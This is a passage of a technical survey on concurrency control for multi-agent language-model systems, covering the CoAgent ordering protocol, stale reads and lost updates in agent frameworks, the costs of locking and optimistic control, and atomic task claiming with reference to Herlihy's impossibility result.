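Lyu and colleagues' protocol, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO), gives every agent a rank at launch, and the run must end as if the agents had worked one at a time in order of rank. For each object, such as a file, a database row or a deployment, CoAgent keeps a list of writes, sorted by rank regardless of the order in which they arrived.

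A read returns the value the object would have if only the reader and lower-ranked agents had written to it. For files, CoAgent saves a copy after each write and answers from the appropriate copy. It can't copy a list of running containers, so it records the output of the listing command after every write. An arbitrary database query has to run on the live database, so CoAgent undoes the writes by agents ranked above the reader, runs the query, and notifies those agents.

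Writes take effect immediately because a live cluster has no buffer to hold them. A problem arises when a lower-ranked agent writes to an object after a higher-ranked one has. CoAgent's response depends on whether the higher-ranked write replaced the old value or built on it.

Suppose x is 100 again and agent 1 has a tool that adds 10 in a single step, but agent 3 sets x to 500 before agent 1 uses the tool. The late addition can't affect the final value, so CoAgent puts it in its list and leaves the live value at 500. If agent 2 then reads x, it gets 110, which is correct for its place in the order.

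If agent 3 has already doubled x from 100 to 200, its result depended on the earlier value, so CoAgent restores 100, adds 10 and doubles again, which gives 220. Adding 10 to the live value would give 210, the result of the opposite order. When CoAgent has several later writes to undo, it starts with the highest rank and works down, because each undo restores the state just before its own write.

The undo steps are the compensations that each tool registers in advance. Before it writes, the tool saves whatever its undo step will need. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the structure and all the rows. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no undo step. CoAgent refuses these until every lower-ranked agent has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may go ahead. By then, no lower-ranked agent can change the facts the action relies on.

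When an agent writes to an object, CoAgent notifies any higher-ranked agents that have read it. CoAgent adds the notice, which contains the new value, to each recipient's context before the model's next step. An agent that had finished its task may have to resume it. The run ends when no agent has anything left to write and no notice is outstanding.

Much of this appeared in earlier database work. Multiversion timestamp ordering, a method from the late 1970s, also assigns each transaction a position in an order and lets it read the latest version from that position or earlier. The older method stores one complete value per writer, which works for overwrites but not for additions, so MTPO stores the operations instead. The older method also aborts a transaction when a late write contradicts an earlier read, whereas MTPO sends a notice. MTPO skips a late write that a newer overwrite would replace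 anyway, which resembles a rule Robert Thomas published in 1979. Calvin, a distributed database design from 2012, sets the order of transactions before running them, as MTPO does with agents.

### Results on the canary and the ten workloads

In the canary run, A ranked ahead of B. The first 15 seconds were the same as in the uncoordinated run. At 15.7 seconds A corrected geo's image, and CoAgent sent B a notice with the new value. B read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was affected, and changed that image with one command. B finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's write. The run took 32.8 seconds, one second more than the uncoordinated run and 17 seconds less than the serial run, and used 1.20 times as many tokens as the serial run.

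The order made B's job easy. Because A ranked first, it wasn't responsible for a canary that came later in the order, and B only had to copy a new image name. If B had ranked first, it would have been right to copy the bad image, and A would have received a notice about a fourth deployment that needed repair. A would then have had to recognise the canary as part of its task, which it failed to do in the uncoordinated run when it saw the same canary during its closing check. A might have paid more attention to a notice than to a line in a listing, but the run that Lyu and colleagues describe doesn't show whether it would have.

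Over all ten workloads, again with deepseek-v4-flash, CoAgent ran at 1.4 times serial speed, whereas locking and optimistic control had saved almost no time. It used 1.15 times as many tokens as serial execution, and its correctness was about 5% lower. In five of the hundred trials, CoAgent notified the agent of a conflict, but the agent misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, which is plausible since they used a low-cost model.

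### The theorem and its assumptions

Lyu and colleagues call their guarantee notified serializability. A run has this property if it behaves like a hypothetical run in which every read returned the right value for the reader's rank from the start, and that hypothetical run is equivalent to the agents running one at a time in rank order. They sketch a proof of the guarantee from three assumptions about the agents.

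*Individual success* is the familiar assumption that an agent completes its task when it runs alone. It also requires whoever assigns the tasks to choose ones that each agent can complete whatever order the agents run in. "Delete the test cluster" and "upgrade the test cluster" don't meet this requirement, because if the deletion runs first, there is no cluster left to upgrade.

*Well-formedness* means that agents act on shared state only through registered tools, the tools access only what they declare, and agents handle each notice before they act again.

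*Correct repair*, which Lyu and colleagues call self-healing, means an agent recognises whether a change undermines its plan and, if so, rewrites exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

The proof starts from an imaginary schedule in which every operation happens once, at its agent's place in the order, and every read returns the value that the real run finally settles on for that place. The real run matches this schedule on writes because CoAgent has put the writes to each object in rank order. It matches on reads because any agent that read an outdated value has since repaired its work and, by assumption, reached the same outcome as if it had read the right value. Every arrow in the imaginary schedule's precedence graph goes from a lower rank to a higher one, so the graph has no cycle and the schedule is serializable in rank order.

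This covers the state after all the agents have finished and handled their notices. Under the same assumptions, all the agents do finish. The lowest-ranked agent never receives a notice about another agent's writes, so it completes its task as if it were alone. Then the next agent receives no new notices and can finish too, and so on up the ranks. Until all of them have finished, the cluster may pass through states that no serial run would produce. For example, B's canary had the bad image for a while. If it had been serving customers, B's repair would have fixed the canary but not the requests that had already failed.

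The theorem holds even though the model's output is random. Mozafari (2026) points out in *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* that serializability constrains the order of reads and writes but does not require a second execution to give identical results. B might have configured the canary slightly differently in a serial run, but the guarantee requires only that some serial run of the same agents could have ended as this one did.

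CoAgent runs most of the protocol without consulting a model. It assigns the ranks, filters the reads, sorts the writes, sends the notices and holds back irreversible actions. The agent has to judge whether a notice matters and what to change in response. Lyu and colleagues write that the framework reapplies the writes it has undone, but when it has undone them on a live database, their middleware leaves the agent to decide whether to try again.

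How much depends on the agents' judgment also varies with their tools. Suppose the agents in the lost update example can only read a number and write a new one. A is to add 10 to 100, B is to double the result, and A ranks first. B reads 100 and writes 200, and then A writes 110. CoAgent treats B's write as a plain overwrite, so it leaves 200 in place and notifies B that it should have read 110. If B responds correctly, it writes 220. If B dismisses the notice, the value stays at 200 and A's update is lost. With single-step tools for adding and doubling, CoAgent could have produced 220 without B's help.

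### Whether a theorem that assumes correct repair is a guarantee

Every theorem about serializability assumes something about the transactions, so assuming correct repair isn't objectionable in itself. But it is a different kind of assumption from the classical one, which programmers can check one transaction at a time. Correct repair concerns how an agent responds to any notice, at any point in its work, while its steps are interleaved with those of other agents. No one can check that by running each agent by itself.

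Still, the assumption leaves agents with much less to do than unaided coordination would. An agent only has to decide what in its own work must change now that it knows the new value. It doesn't have to discover the conflict, negotiate an order or undo anyone else's work. Agents also never read what higher-ranked agents write, so a bad repair can mislead only the agents that come later in the order.

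The guarantee is conditional for deepseek-v4-flash, and the condition failed in 5% of trials. Other experiments suggest that this rate depends heavily on the model and the wording of the notice.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a value after an agent had read it and before the agent acted on it. In one set of 16 tasks, a clinic moved an appointment to another location while Claude Opus 5 was booking it. Opus 5 succeeded in none of the tasks without extra information, in 2 when the review page included a reminder to check the source, and in 15 when the page showed the new location. This result favours the design of CoAgent, whose notices include the new value.

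The same researchers also changed the policy limit during insurance approvals. Opus 5 checked the limit again unprompted and got all 10 right. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 when the page showed the current policy, although that gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In both settings the agent only had to use a new value before committing, whereas in CoAgent, B had to find and correct something it had already built.

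*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how the contents of a notice affect whether models retry an action that a safety check has just blocked because it is no longer safe. Four small open models (Gemma4-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B) retried the action 48.2% of the time when the notice only reported a new version and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried it 26.6% of the time when the data was current. The rate fell to 5.2% when the notice also stated that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition.

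CoAgent's notices can't include the condition, because CoAgent has no information about why the agent needed the value. They most resemble the notices that supplied current data without a reason. After those notices, Llama-3.2-3B retried 86.7% of the time and Qwen3-4B 1.2%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. Retrying was also wrong in every case, so the experiment didn't test whether models can recognise a harmless change.

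Agents do worse when they have to notice a change without help. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that agents often come across evidence that an assumption no longer holds, but fail to work out the cause and change their strategy. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that would give them the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. An agent might avoid a planted answer because it looks like cheating, so this result is weaker evidence of how agents handle ordinary surprises. But A's dismissal of the canary fits the pattern.

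### Letting code decide what matters

The alternative is to take the judgment away from the model. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team led from Huawei, does this with a system called ATR. Developers write down the conditions that justify an action, and ATR rechecks the relevant ones if something changes. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100. If the limit falls to £90, ATR lets the refund stand, but if it falls to £50, ATR blocks it. If the customer's name changes, ATR updates the name and leaves the decision alone.

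ATR gave the outcome the developers had specified for all 15 kinds of change in the main test, which used no language model. It can fail when nobody has recorded a condition or dependency. When the team removed the link between a crucial fact and the pending action in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe trials, ATR allowed the unsafe action in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of them, so nearly every missing link led to an error. ATR also doesn't repair anything. It would have stopped B from creating a canary on an outdated image, but B had already created the canary when A changed geo.

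Code can check a repair even if it can't make one. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that guarantees have to come from a deterministic component that records what agents read and write, however the model behaves. They would let an agent repair its own work and accept the result only if it satisfies stated rules. On the cluster, a suitable rule would require a canary to run the same image as the deployment it copies. Checking this at the end would catch the mistake if B misjudged the notice, provided someone had thought of the rule. Mraz and colleagues leave open when a system should let an agent attempt a repair and when it should roll the work back.

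He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, treat the agent as untrusted throughout. Under the stricter of their two standards, a change may commit only if every value the agent saw while reasoning is still the same. A's repairs would have disqualified B's work, as they did under optimistic control. The looser standard lets a change commit if a registered rule accepts it in the new state. This avoids some restarts, but again someone has to write the rule.

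### Tools that declare what they touch

CoAgent's mechanical steps rely on each tool to declare what it reads, what it writes and how to undo its changes. The AIOpsLab agents normally work through bash, a command line that can run almost anything but doesn't provide these declarations. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second agent, the ToolSmith, which may inspect the cluster but not change it. When a working agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it describes the tool it needs or submits a bash command. The ToolSmith then writes a tool with the necessary declarations and undo step.

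The test covered 71 AIOpsLab tasks, and the ToolSmith started with no tools. Both the ToolSmith and the working agent ran on deepseek-v4-pro, with a limit of 40 rounds per task. The working agent completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with the same model and plain bash. It took 4,910 seconds instead of 6,118 and cost $0.64 instead of $0.75, including the ToolSmith's share. The ToolSmith ended with 25 tools, half of which existed after the first 13 tasks.

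This is a good result for the tools, but it isn't evidence about concurrency. No other agent was changing the cluster, so there were no conflicts to report and no late writes to order. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the tool list serving as a checklist. For instance, seeing a tool that lists service ports can remind an agent to compare them. The ToolSmith also kept one session across all 71 tasks, while the bash agent had no knowledge of earlier faults, so some of the gain may come from memory. A bash agent with notes from previous tasks would have been a fairer comparison.

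The ToolSmith is also a language model, so the mechanical part of the protocol depends on a model's judgment too. The model makes that judgment once per tool instead of once per conflict, and a developer could review 25 tools by hand. CoAgent makes sure each call specifies the objects it is supposed to act on, but that doesn't reveal effects on other objects, such as the cluster's own follow-up changes.

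If a declaration leaves out an object, CoAgent doesn't notify the agents that have read that object or filter their reads. The run may then end in a wrong state with no error message. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their declared conditions didn't cover, such as another job starting to use a file that an agent was about to delete. Their condition check let all five through. A check on version numbers stopped three, but missed the two in which the change was in a different table. He and Yu state that their theorems don't cover a run with an omitted dependency. Notified serializability doesn't cover such a run either.

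People and programs that bypass CoAgent cause a similar problem, because they have no rank. Suppose an agent changes a deployment and an engineer then edits the same deployment by hand. If CoAgent later undoes the agent's change by restoring the saved configuration, it can also erase the engineer's edit, which is a lost update.

### Choosing the order, and more than two agents

CoAgent fixes the order at launch, and the theorem assumes that any order is acceptable. If ranks follow launch times, the result is also strictly serializable, since an agent that finishes before another starts has the lower rank. But little is known at launch about how long each task will take or what it will read and write. If an hour-long task starts a minute before an agent that has to send an invoice, the invoice can't be sent until the long task finishes, even if the two tasks share no state. Reversing the ranks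 would remove the wait. Someone has to choose between keeping to real-time order and letting short tasks with irreversible steps go first.

Lyu and colleagues tested only pairs of agents. A method like theirs would be most useful for larger groups, where agents can no longer take turns. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) calls turn-taking completely infeasible if hundreds or thousands of developers start agents on one codebase. CoAgent lets the agents work at the same time, but every repair is a new write and may trigger further repairs by agents higher in the order.

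If every agent reads what all lower-ranked agents write, and rewrites its own result after each notice, the maximum number of writes doubles with each agent. Agent 1 writes once, agent 2 up to twice and agent 10 up to 512 times. An agent can handle notices that arrive together with one repair, so actual runs should stay far below this maximum. If each agent reads only the result of the one before it, agent 10 writes at most ten times.

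The risk of failure also grows with the number of important notices. The 5% failure rate comes from trials with two agents, where few notices can matter. If an agent misjudged one important notice in twenty, and the mistakes were independent, a run with ten such notices would fail about 40% of the time.

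## Stale reads and lost updates in agent frameworks: how common and how costly

Lyu and colleagues created every conflict on their cluster by hand, so their results don't show how often agents interfere in ordinary use. Bug reports are one place to look. According to a report filed in May 2026, the to-do list that ByteDance's agent application deer-flow displays while its agents work disappears when the run finishes. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced this fault and measured how often agents act on outdated values, how often that changes their decisions, and how much overhead it takes to prevent this.

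### The disappearing to-do list

deer-flow runs on LangGraph, a framework in which the steps of a workflow share a record with named fields. Each step returns new values for some of the fields, and by default a new value replaces the old one. In deer-flow, the list builds up over the run until a later step returns an update with the list field set to "none". LangGraph then replaces the list with nothing, and no error appears.

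The fix gives the field a reducer, a function that combines the old value with the new one. Khan put two items in the list and ran the later step. Both items disappeared without deer-flow's reducer and remained with it. But the reducer conflicted with another component, which declares the same field with a different type. Removing the reducer brings the first bug back, so both components have to follow the same rule for the field.

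Khan classes the bug as a lost update, but it doesn't require concurrency. The overwriting step comes after the steps that fill the list, so the list is lost even when the steps run one at a time, a history that serializability allows. The step itself is wrong because it replaces a field it should leave unchanged, and serializability assumes that each step is correct when run alone.

Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory, lets several agents share one block of text. Khan had four agents using gpt-4o, a 2024 model, read a shared plan at the same time and each append a next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, which is consistent with only one addition surviving each round. Letta's documentation warns about such losses and advises having each agent write in its own section.

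LangGraph catches some collisions by stopping with an error when two parallel steps write the same field in the same round and the field has no reducer. Khan searched GitHub for the error's text and found it in issues or proposed changes from 34 outside projects. Developers clearly run into the problem, but the search doesn't measure what share of runs it affects. It also misses silent losses, which leave no error, and may include false alarms, since one bug report describes the error appearing when parallel steps update different fields.

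### What counts as a stale generation

Most of Khan's measurements concern a different fault, the stale generation. In this fault, an agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is generating its output, and the first then commits work based on the old value. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the traveller moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent then books the 14th.

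For the formal definition, let operation i read at time r(i) and commit at time w(i). It is a stale generation if an operation j by a different agent wrote an item that i had read, the value j wrote differs from the value i read, and

r(i) < w(j) < w(i).

This condition is stricter than serializability. In the precedence graph, it produces an arrow from i to j, but a history is non-serializable only if the arrows form a cycle. The flight booking is equivalent to a serial run in which the agent books first and the traveller changes the date afterwards. Because the two operations overlapped, that order is also consistent with real time. A strictly serializable database would therefore allow the booking, even though it leaves the traveller with the wrong ticket.

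In Khan's model, a run without stale generations is serializable in order of commit. Each operation does all its reading at one moment and commits all its writes at another. If everything it read still has the same value when it commits, the whole operation could have happened at the moment of commit. Optimistic concurrency control enforces nearly the same condition by checking an operation's reads before letting it commit.

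On the Kubernetes cluster, agent A repaired three deployments using a list that no longer included all the affected ones. The definition would cover this error only if the list counted as an item in the log. It wouldn't cover the case of agent B, whose canary ended up with the bad image, because B had already created the canary when A changed geo.

### The dispute over frequency

*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li et al., ICML 2026) argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are concurrency failures that developers mistake for poor communication or coordination. In its main example, one coding agent reads a file and writes code that calls a function in it. Before that agent finishes, another agent renames the function. Each has done its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs.

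Yang and colleagues estimate the scale of the problem from published failure counts. In MAST, a collection of annotated logs from seven multi-agent frameworks, misalignment between agents accounts for 36.9% of failures, which Yang and colleagues trace to stale reads and inconsistent state. They also cite figures from the benchmark Silo-Bench of 37.2% for agents submitting an answer too early and 29.9% for agents failing to reach consensus.

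These figures are upper limits at best, because Yang and colleagues reassign whole categories and don't report checking individual logs for a conflicting read and write. Some of the failures would happen without concurrency. One failure listed in MAST, an agent acting against its own reasoning, can happen when no other agent is running. An agent can also submit too early in a serial run if it goes first. Making it wait for the others would prevent that, but serializability doesn't require this.

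They also cite systems whose results depend on how they schedule agents. CodeR resolved 22% of software issues with a graph that ordered dependent tasks and 10% without it. Order evidently matters, although removing the graph also removes the agents' plan. MegaAgent took 800 seconds with parallel groups of agents and 4,505 seconds without them, but this measures the benefit of parallel work, not how often conflicts occur.

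Khan looked for conflicts directly, by running a detector for stale generations on the MAST logs and on new sessions with gpt-4o:

| Logs or sessions | With a stale generation |
|---|---|
| MAST logs that Khan's program could parse | 0 of 600 |
| Five workflow templates without shared state | 0 of 500 |
| One template with a shared workspace | 90 of 100 |
| Planner, then executor | 1 of 100 |
| Reporter, triager and engineer | 35 of 100 |
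| Editor and reviewer who both read before either writes | 100 of 100 |

The public release of MAST contains 1,242 logs, and Khan's program couldn't parse 642 of them, or 52%. It parsed only 13 of the 597 logs from the AG2 framework and none from AppWorld, so the parsed logs aren't a random sample. Khan's upper limit of 0.61% on the true rate, at 95% confidence, therefore applies only to logs like the ones the program parsed. Across the whole release, the rate could be as high as 52%. Khan suspects that the unparsed systems coordinate by sending messages and rarely share state, but hasn't checked their logs.

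A computer-checked proof shows that the detector reports a stale generation exactly when its input contains one. The proof doesn't cover the program that turns a log into a list of reads and writes. It names each shared item by tool and field, so it might treat one file as two items if agents access it through different tools.

Even among the 600 parsed logs, few contain an agent that reads a shared item before another agent writes it. The zero count therefore mostly reflects how rarely these systems share state this way, and is weak evidence about what happens when they do.

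Yang and colleagues also define shared state more broadly, counting an agent's mailbox because other agents can write to it. They call it a concurrency failure if one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts work before the correction arrives. Khan's program checks only tool calls, so it would miss this failure even in a log it could parse. Khan's count of zero is evidence against the claim that stale reads through tools explain much of MAST, but it doesn't measure how often agents act on outdated messages.

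The six templates come from a separate experiment. Khan modelled them on published examples for LangGraph and a similar framework, AutoGen. In the shared-workspace template, a planner, an executor and a monitor read and update fields for the task, progress and notes. The other five templates have no field that one agent could change after another had read it. As Khan acknowledges, the contrast between 90% and 0% follows largely from the definition. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary design produces stale generations in most sessions without anyone trying to cause them.

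The agents in that experiment took turns, so the stale values came from earlier turns, not from two models generating at once. Many of the differences may also have been trivial. In the one case Khan describes in detail, the task was to plan and execute the organisation of a file store when the executor read it, and the planner later changed it to continuing the execution. The definition also requires a later commit by the executor, but Khan gives times only for the read and the planner's write.

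The last three rows of the table show how much the rate depends on the workflow. Khan designed those workloads to cover a range, so averaging them would be meaningless. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary the level of conflict, because an overall success rate can't distinguish concurrency failures from failures by agents that can't do the task. Running the same tasks both in parallel and one at a time, as Lyu and colleagues did on the cluster, would distinguish the two, but the tasks would have to come from ordinary use.

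### Whether the outdated value mattered

A stale generation does no harm if the agent would have made the same decision with the new value. To check whether decisions would have changed, Khan took agents that had acted on an outdated value, gave them the same prompt with the current value, and compared the decisions. The cases came from recorded sessions of the editor–reviewer and triage workloads.

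The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. The rates differ because the agents depended to different degrees on what they had read. The reviewer had to assess the shared document, the engineer needed a priority level but could often work from the ticket alone, and the editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on the document's earlier contents. In the editor–reviewer workload, then, staleness affected the result in only 43 of the 143 stale generations.

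A language model judged whether the free-text decisions differed. A person who coded 60 of the pairs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 59. The model also found no changed decisions for the editor, which suggests that it didn't count ordinary variation in wording as a change.

But in all of these recorded cases, the outdated value was an empty field, because the reviewer had read the document before anyone had written it. The test therefore compared reviewing an empty document with reviewing a written one, so a changed decision is hardly surprising. A simple rule against reviewing empty documents would have prevented the problem.

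Only a separate controlled test replaced one real value with another. An agent had to assign one of three priority levels, and its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases (75%). Changes that crossed a boundary between levels almost always altered the decision, while changes within a level didn't. The 75% figure therefore depends on how many of the chosen pairs crossed a boundary and isn't an estimate for agents in general.

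Preventing harm by checking for outdated values also stops harmless work. Zheng and colleagues measured this with scripted changes to a PostgreSQL database. A check on version numbers blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a change, whereas a check on the actual safety condition blocked none. Over all the tests, including those where the correct response was to stop, 38.1% ended in a safe, completed action under the version check and 74.4% under the condition check. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of changes, so the gap would differ in practice.

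The study also found that the software should record which version an agent has read, instead of asking the model to report it. Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, so the version check let an outdated action through. This caused unsafe writes in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions, compared with none when the software supplied the number.

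### What retries and locks cost

Khan measured the cost of retries with groups of gpt-4o-mini agents competing for shared items. Between 2 and 16 agents wrote to a single item, or 8 agents to between 2 and 32 items. Over 155 pairs of sessions, with and without optimistic control, the extra tokens followed a straight line:

extra tokens ≈ 108% × abort rate.

With 0.1 aborts per operation, token use rises by about 11%. Each abort adds about as many tokens as one operation uses, because the agent has to generate its output again. Without aborts, the check adds almost no tokens.

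Locking raised the cost of a session in the triage workload but made no clear difference to cost in the other two workloads with either model. In triage, the cost rose from $0.0032 without coordination to $0.0052 with locking on gpt-4o, or 1.6 times as much. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from $0.0124 to $0.0277, and Khan gives 2.3 times as the upper limit.

Khan also reports that optimistic control used no more tokens than no coordination in these three workloads, apart from an increase of about 8% in one of them in a follow-up analysis. Khan set the probability of an abort at 5% in that follow-up, so the increase doesn't reflect how often real conflicts caused aborts. In the editor–reviewer workload, both methods also discarded the reviewer's commit in every session, and this lost work doesn't add to token use unless someone repeats the review.

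Optimistic control also let stale generations through in 3 of 100 triage sessions. The triager read the ticket and passed on its decision in conversation without writing to the shared store. The reporter then changed the ticket. The runtime missed the conflict because it skipped the check for operations that wrote nothing. An agent that only reads can still influence others through its messages, so its reads need checking too.

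Lyu and colleagues found much higher token use on the Kubernetes and office workloads. Each two-agent trial averaged 0.95 aborts, or about 0.48 per task. Khan's line would predict 51% more tokens at that rate, but optimistic control used 83% more than serial execution.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from which agent has to restart. In the canary run, B restarted, and its task accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total time. B's share of the tokens was probably even higher, because a model reprocesses its growing context at every step. The second attempt may also have taken more steps than the first.

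The results for time differ mainly because the researchers used different baselines. Lyu and colleagues compared each method with serial execution, and Khan compared each with uncoordinated agents. On the cluster and office workloads, uncoordinated agents ran at about 1.5 times serial speed, so locking took roughly 1.4 times as long as no coordination, and optimistic control took 1.6 times as long. In Khan's triage workload on Claude Sonnet 4.5, locking roughly doubled the median time, from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. Compared with uncoordinated agents, Khan's worst case for locking is slower than Lyu and colleagues' average.

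So the two sets of results are broadly compatible. The overhead of an abort is roughly the work the agent has to repeat. Khan's operations were single outputs, and many of them committed without a conflict, whereas Lyu and colleagues restarted whole tasks, on workloads they had designed to conflict.

Longer tasks abort more often and repeat more work after each abort. Suppose that once every ten minutes on average, at random times, another agent changes something an agent has read. An operation that takes 6 seconds has a 1% chance of a conflict, and a 30-second task has a 5% chance. An hour-long task would finish without a conflict only about once in 400 attempts. The low overhead in Khan's results therefore supports optimistic control for short operations, but not for an agent that works for an hour before committing.

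### Better models, ordinary databases or eventual agreement

Yang and colleagues argue against several groups who think multi-agent systems don't need new forms of concurrency control, including those who expect better models to resolve conflicts by themselves. They say conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. They add that negotiation in natural language uses inference compute, and that nobody can inspect or debug coordination that exists only in a model's weights.

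Khan has some support for the point about model quality. When workflows let one agent read a field while another wrote it, stale generations occurred in all 20 runs of each workflow on gpt-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.2. But a conflict doesn't always lead to a failure. A better model might check a value again before acting, as Claude Opus 5 did unprompted in all ten insurance approvals, and a faster one leaves less time for the value to change. This is the best answer to Yang and colleagues, although it works only if the agent can see the change before it acts. Checking again would not have helped B, which had already finished its canary when geo changed.

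*Stop Hardcoding Multi-Agent Workflows That General Agents Will Outgrow* (2026), another ICML position paper, makes the related objection that fixed roles and task assignments suit one generation of models and hold back the next. This is a good argument against dividing up the work in advance to avoid conflicts, but a weaker one against version checks or locks, which leave agents free to choose their own roles.

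Others think existing database techniques are enough. Yang and colleagues reply that agents are nondeterministic, that they act on meaning, and that their inference costs orders of magnitude more than a database operation. The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because uncoordinated agents need inference too. The relevant cost is what coordination adds, which Khan measured at about one repeated output per abort. Mozafari also pointed out that nondeterminism doesn't rule out serializability. Standard methods can therefore work well for short operations on a store that keeps unfinished writes private. Yang and colleagues have a stronger case when tasks are long or when actions take effect immediately, as they do on a live cluster.

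The last group would let agents work on separate copies and merge them later. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) have merge rules that guarantee all copies eventually match. Yang and colleagues object that matching copies can still be wrong. In the example of the two budgets, every copy can show each budget at −50, even though the total breaks the owner's rule.

The best answer is that many shared items have no such rule. A merge that keeps every addition would have preserved the 18 steps lost from Letta's shared plan without locks or retries. Khan accepts that merging can be enough when the order of the changes doesn't matter. But each of the four agents chose its next step without seeing what the other three chose, so the merged plan could contain the same step four times.

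## Claiming tasks and calling tools: steps that must take effect one at a time

Agents that share a plan can avoid choosing the same step if each agent claims a step before starting it. The claim has to take effect at a single instant, as linearizability requires of every operation, or two agents' claims to the same step can both succeed. Anthropic published an experiment in February 2026 in which 16 agents used such claims to divide up a large programming project.

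### Lock files in a shared repository

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler from scratch, with no agent managing the others. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

Each agent had its own copy of the code and exchanged changes with a central repository through git, a version control system. To claim a task, an agent created a text file named after the task, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a folder called current_tasks. When the agent finished, it fetched and merged the other agents' changes, pushed its own work to the central repository and removed the file.

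A task belongs to the agent whose push succeeds first, because two agents can create the same file in their own copies at the same time. By default, git accepts a push only if it builds on the latest version in the central repository. Suppose A and B both start from version 50 and both add parse_if_statement.txt. A's push arrives first and creates version 51. Git rejects B's push because it builds on version 50, so B has to fetch version 51, where it finds A's claim and picks another task. A's claim took effect at the instant the central repository moved from version 50 to 51.

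If A names its file parse_if_statement.txt and B names its file fix_if_parsing.txt, both claims succeed, because git treats them as unrelated files even though they refer to the same task. If the two files have the same name and identical contents, git merges them without reporting a conflict, and B may think the claim is its own. Writing the agent's name in the file prevents this. Course slides from UT Austin do so in a simplified version of Carlini's design, and note that any atomic (indivisible) claim would work. Their exercise uses mkdir, which creates a folder and fails if the folder already exists.

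Claiming tasks worked well while the agents had hundreds of failing tests to choose from. Then they started compiling the Linux kernel, which Carlini describes as one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Stricter locking would have stopped the overwriting, but it would have left 15 agents idle.

Carlini instead split the task by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, while the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved the files the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs required a further search.

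### Why reading the list first is not enough

A simpler method would be to keep a list of tasks in a shared file and tell each agent to write its name beside a free one. This fails in the same way as the lost update. A and B both read that a task is free, write their names beside it, and start work.

Having each agent read the list again after writing doesn't help. A can write its name, see it there and start the task. B, which read the list before A wrote to it, then writes its own name over A's, sees it there and starts the same task. A could wait before checking, but B may still write after A checks.

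*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code agents, working in separate copies of a project, that each created a database migration (a numbered file of changes to a database's structure) with the number 267. The second migration silently overwrote the first. Each agent had presumably found that 266 was the highest number and added one. A shared counter that returned the next number and advanced in a single step would have given them 267 and 268. Claiming the number with mkdir inside each agent's own copy would not have helped, because both commands would have succeeded.

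Clearer instructions can't fix the read-then-write method in general. Herlihy proved in *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991) that two processes can't reliably agree on a winner using only reads and writes of shared items if each must finish in a finite number of its own steps, however slow the other is. This condition is called wait-freedom.

The proof supposes that such a method exists. At first either process could win. Herlihy shows that, because the method has to finish, it must reach a point where the next step decides the winner. Say A wins if A moves next, and B wins if B does.

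Suppose A's next step is a read. B can't see a read, so if A reads and then pauses, B continues as if A hadn't moved and concludes that B has won. But A's read was supposed to have already decided that A wins. So both next steps must be writes. If they write to different items, the shared state is the same whichever write comes first, so the order can't determine the winner. If they write to the same item and B goes first, A's write erases B's. A then can't tell that B wrote and concludes that A has won, although B's write had already decided that B wins. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such method exists.

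This result has two workarounds, but neither is much use for agents. Reads and writes are enough if processes may wait for each other, but a process that stalls at the wrong moment can then hold up the rest. Processes that make random choices can also reach agreement with reads and writes alone, but they do so with coin flips at specific points in a carefully designed protocol, and the ordinary randomness in a language model's output doesn't have the same effect.

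The usual solution is an operation called test-and-set, which marks an item as taken and returns its previous state in one indivisible step. The agent that gets back "free" owns the task, and every other agent gets "taken". This works for any number of agents, provided the losers don't need to know who won. Herlihy proved that three processes can't use test-and-set to agree on the winner, even if they can also use ordinary reads and writes.

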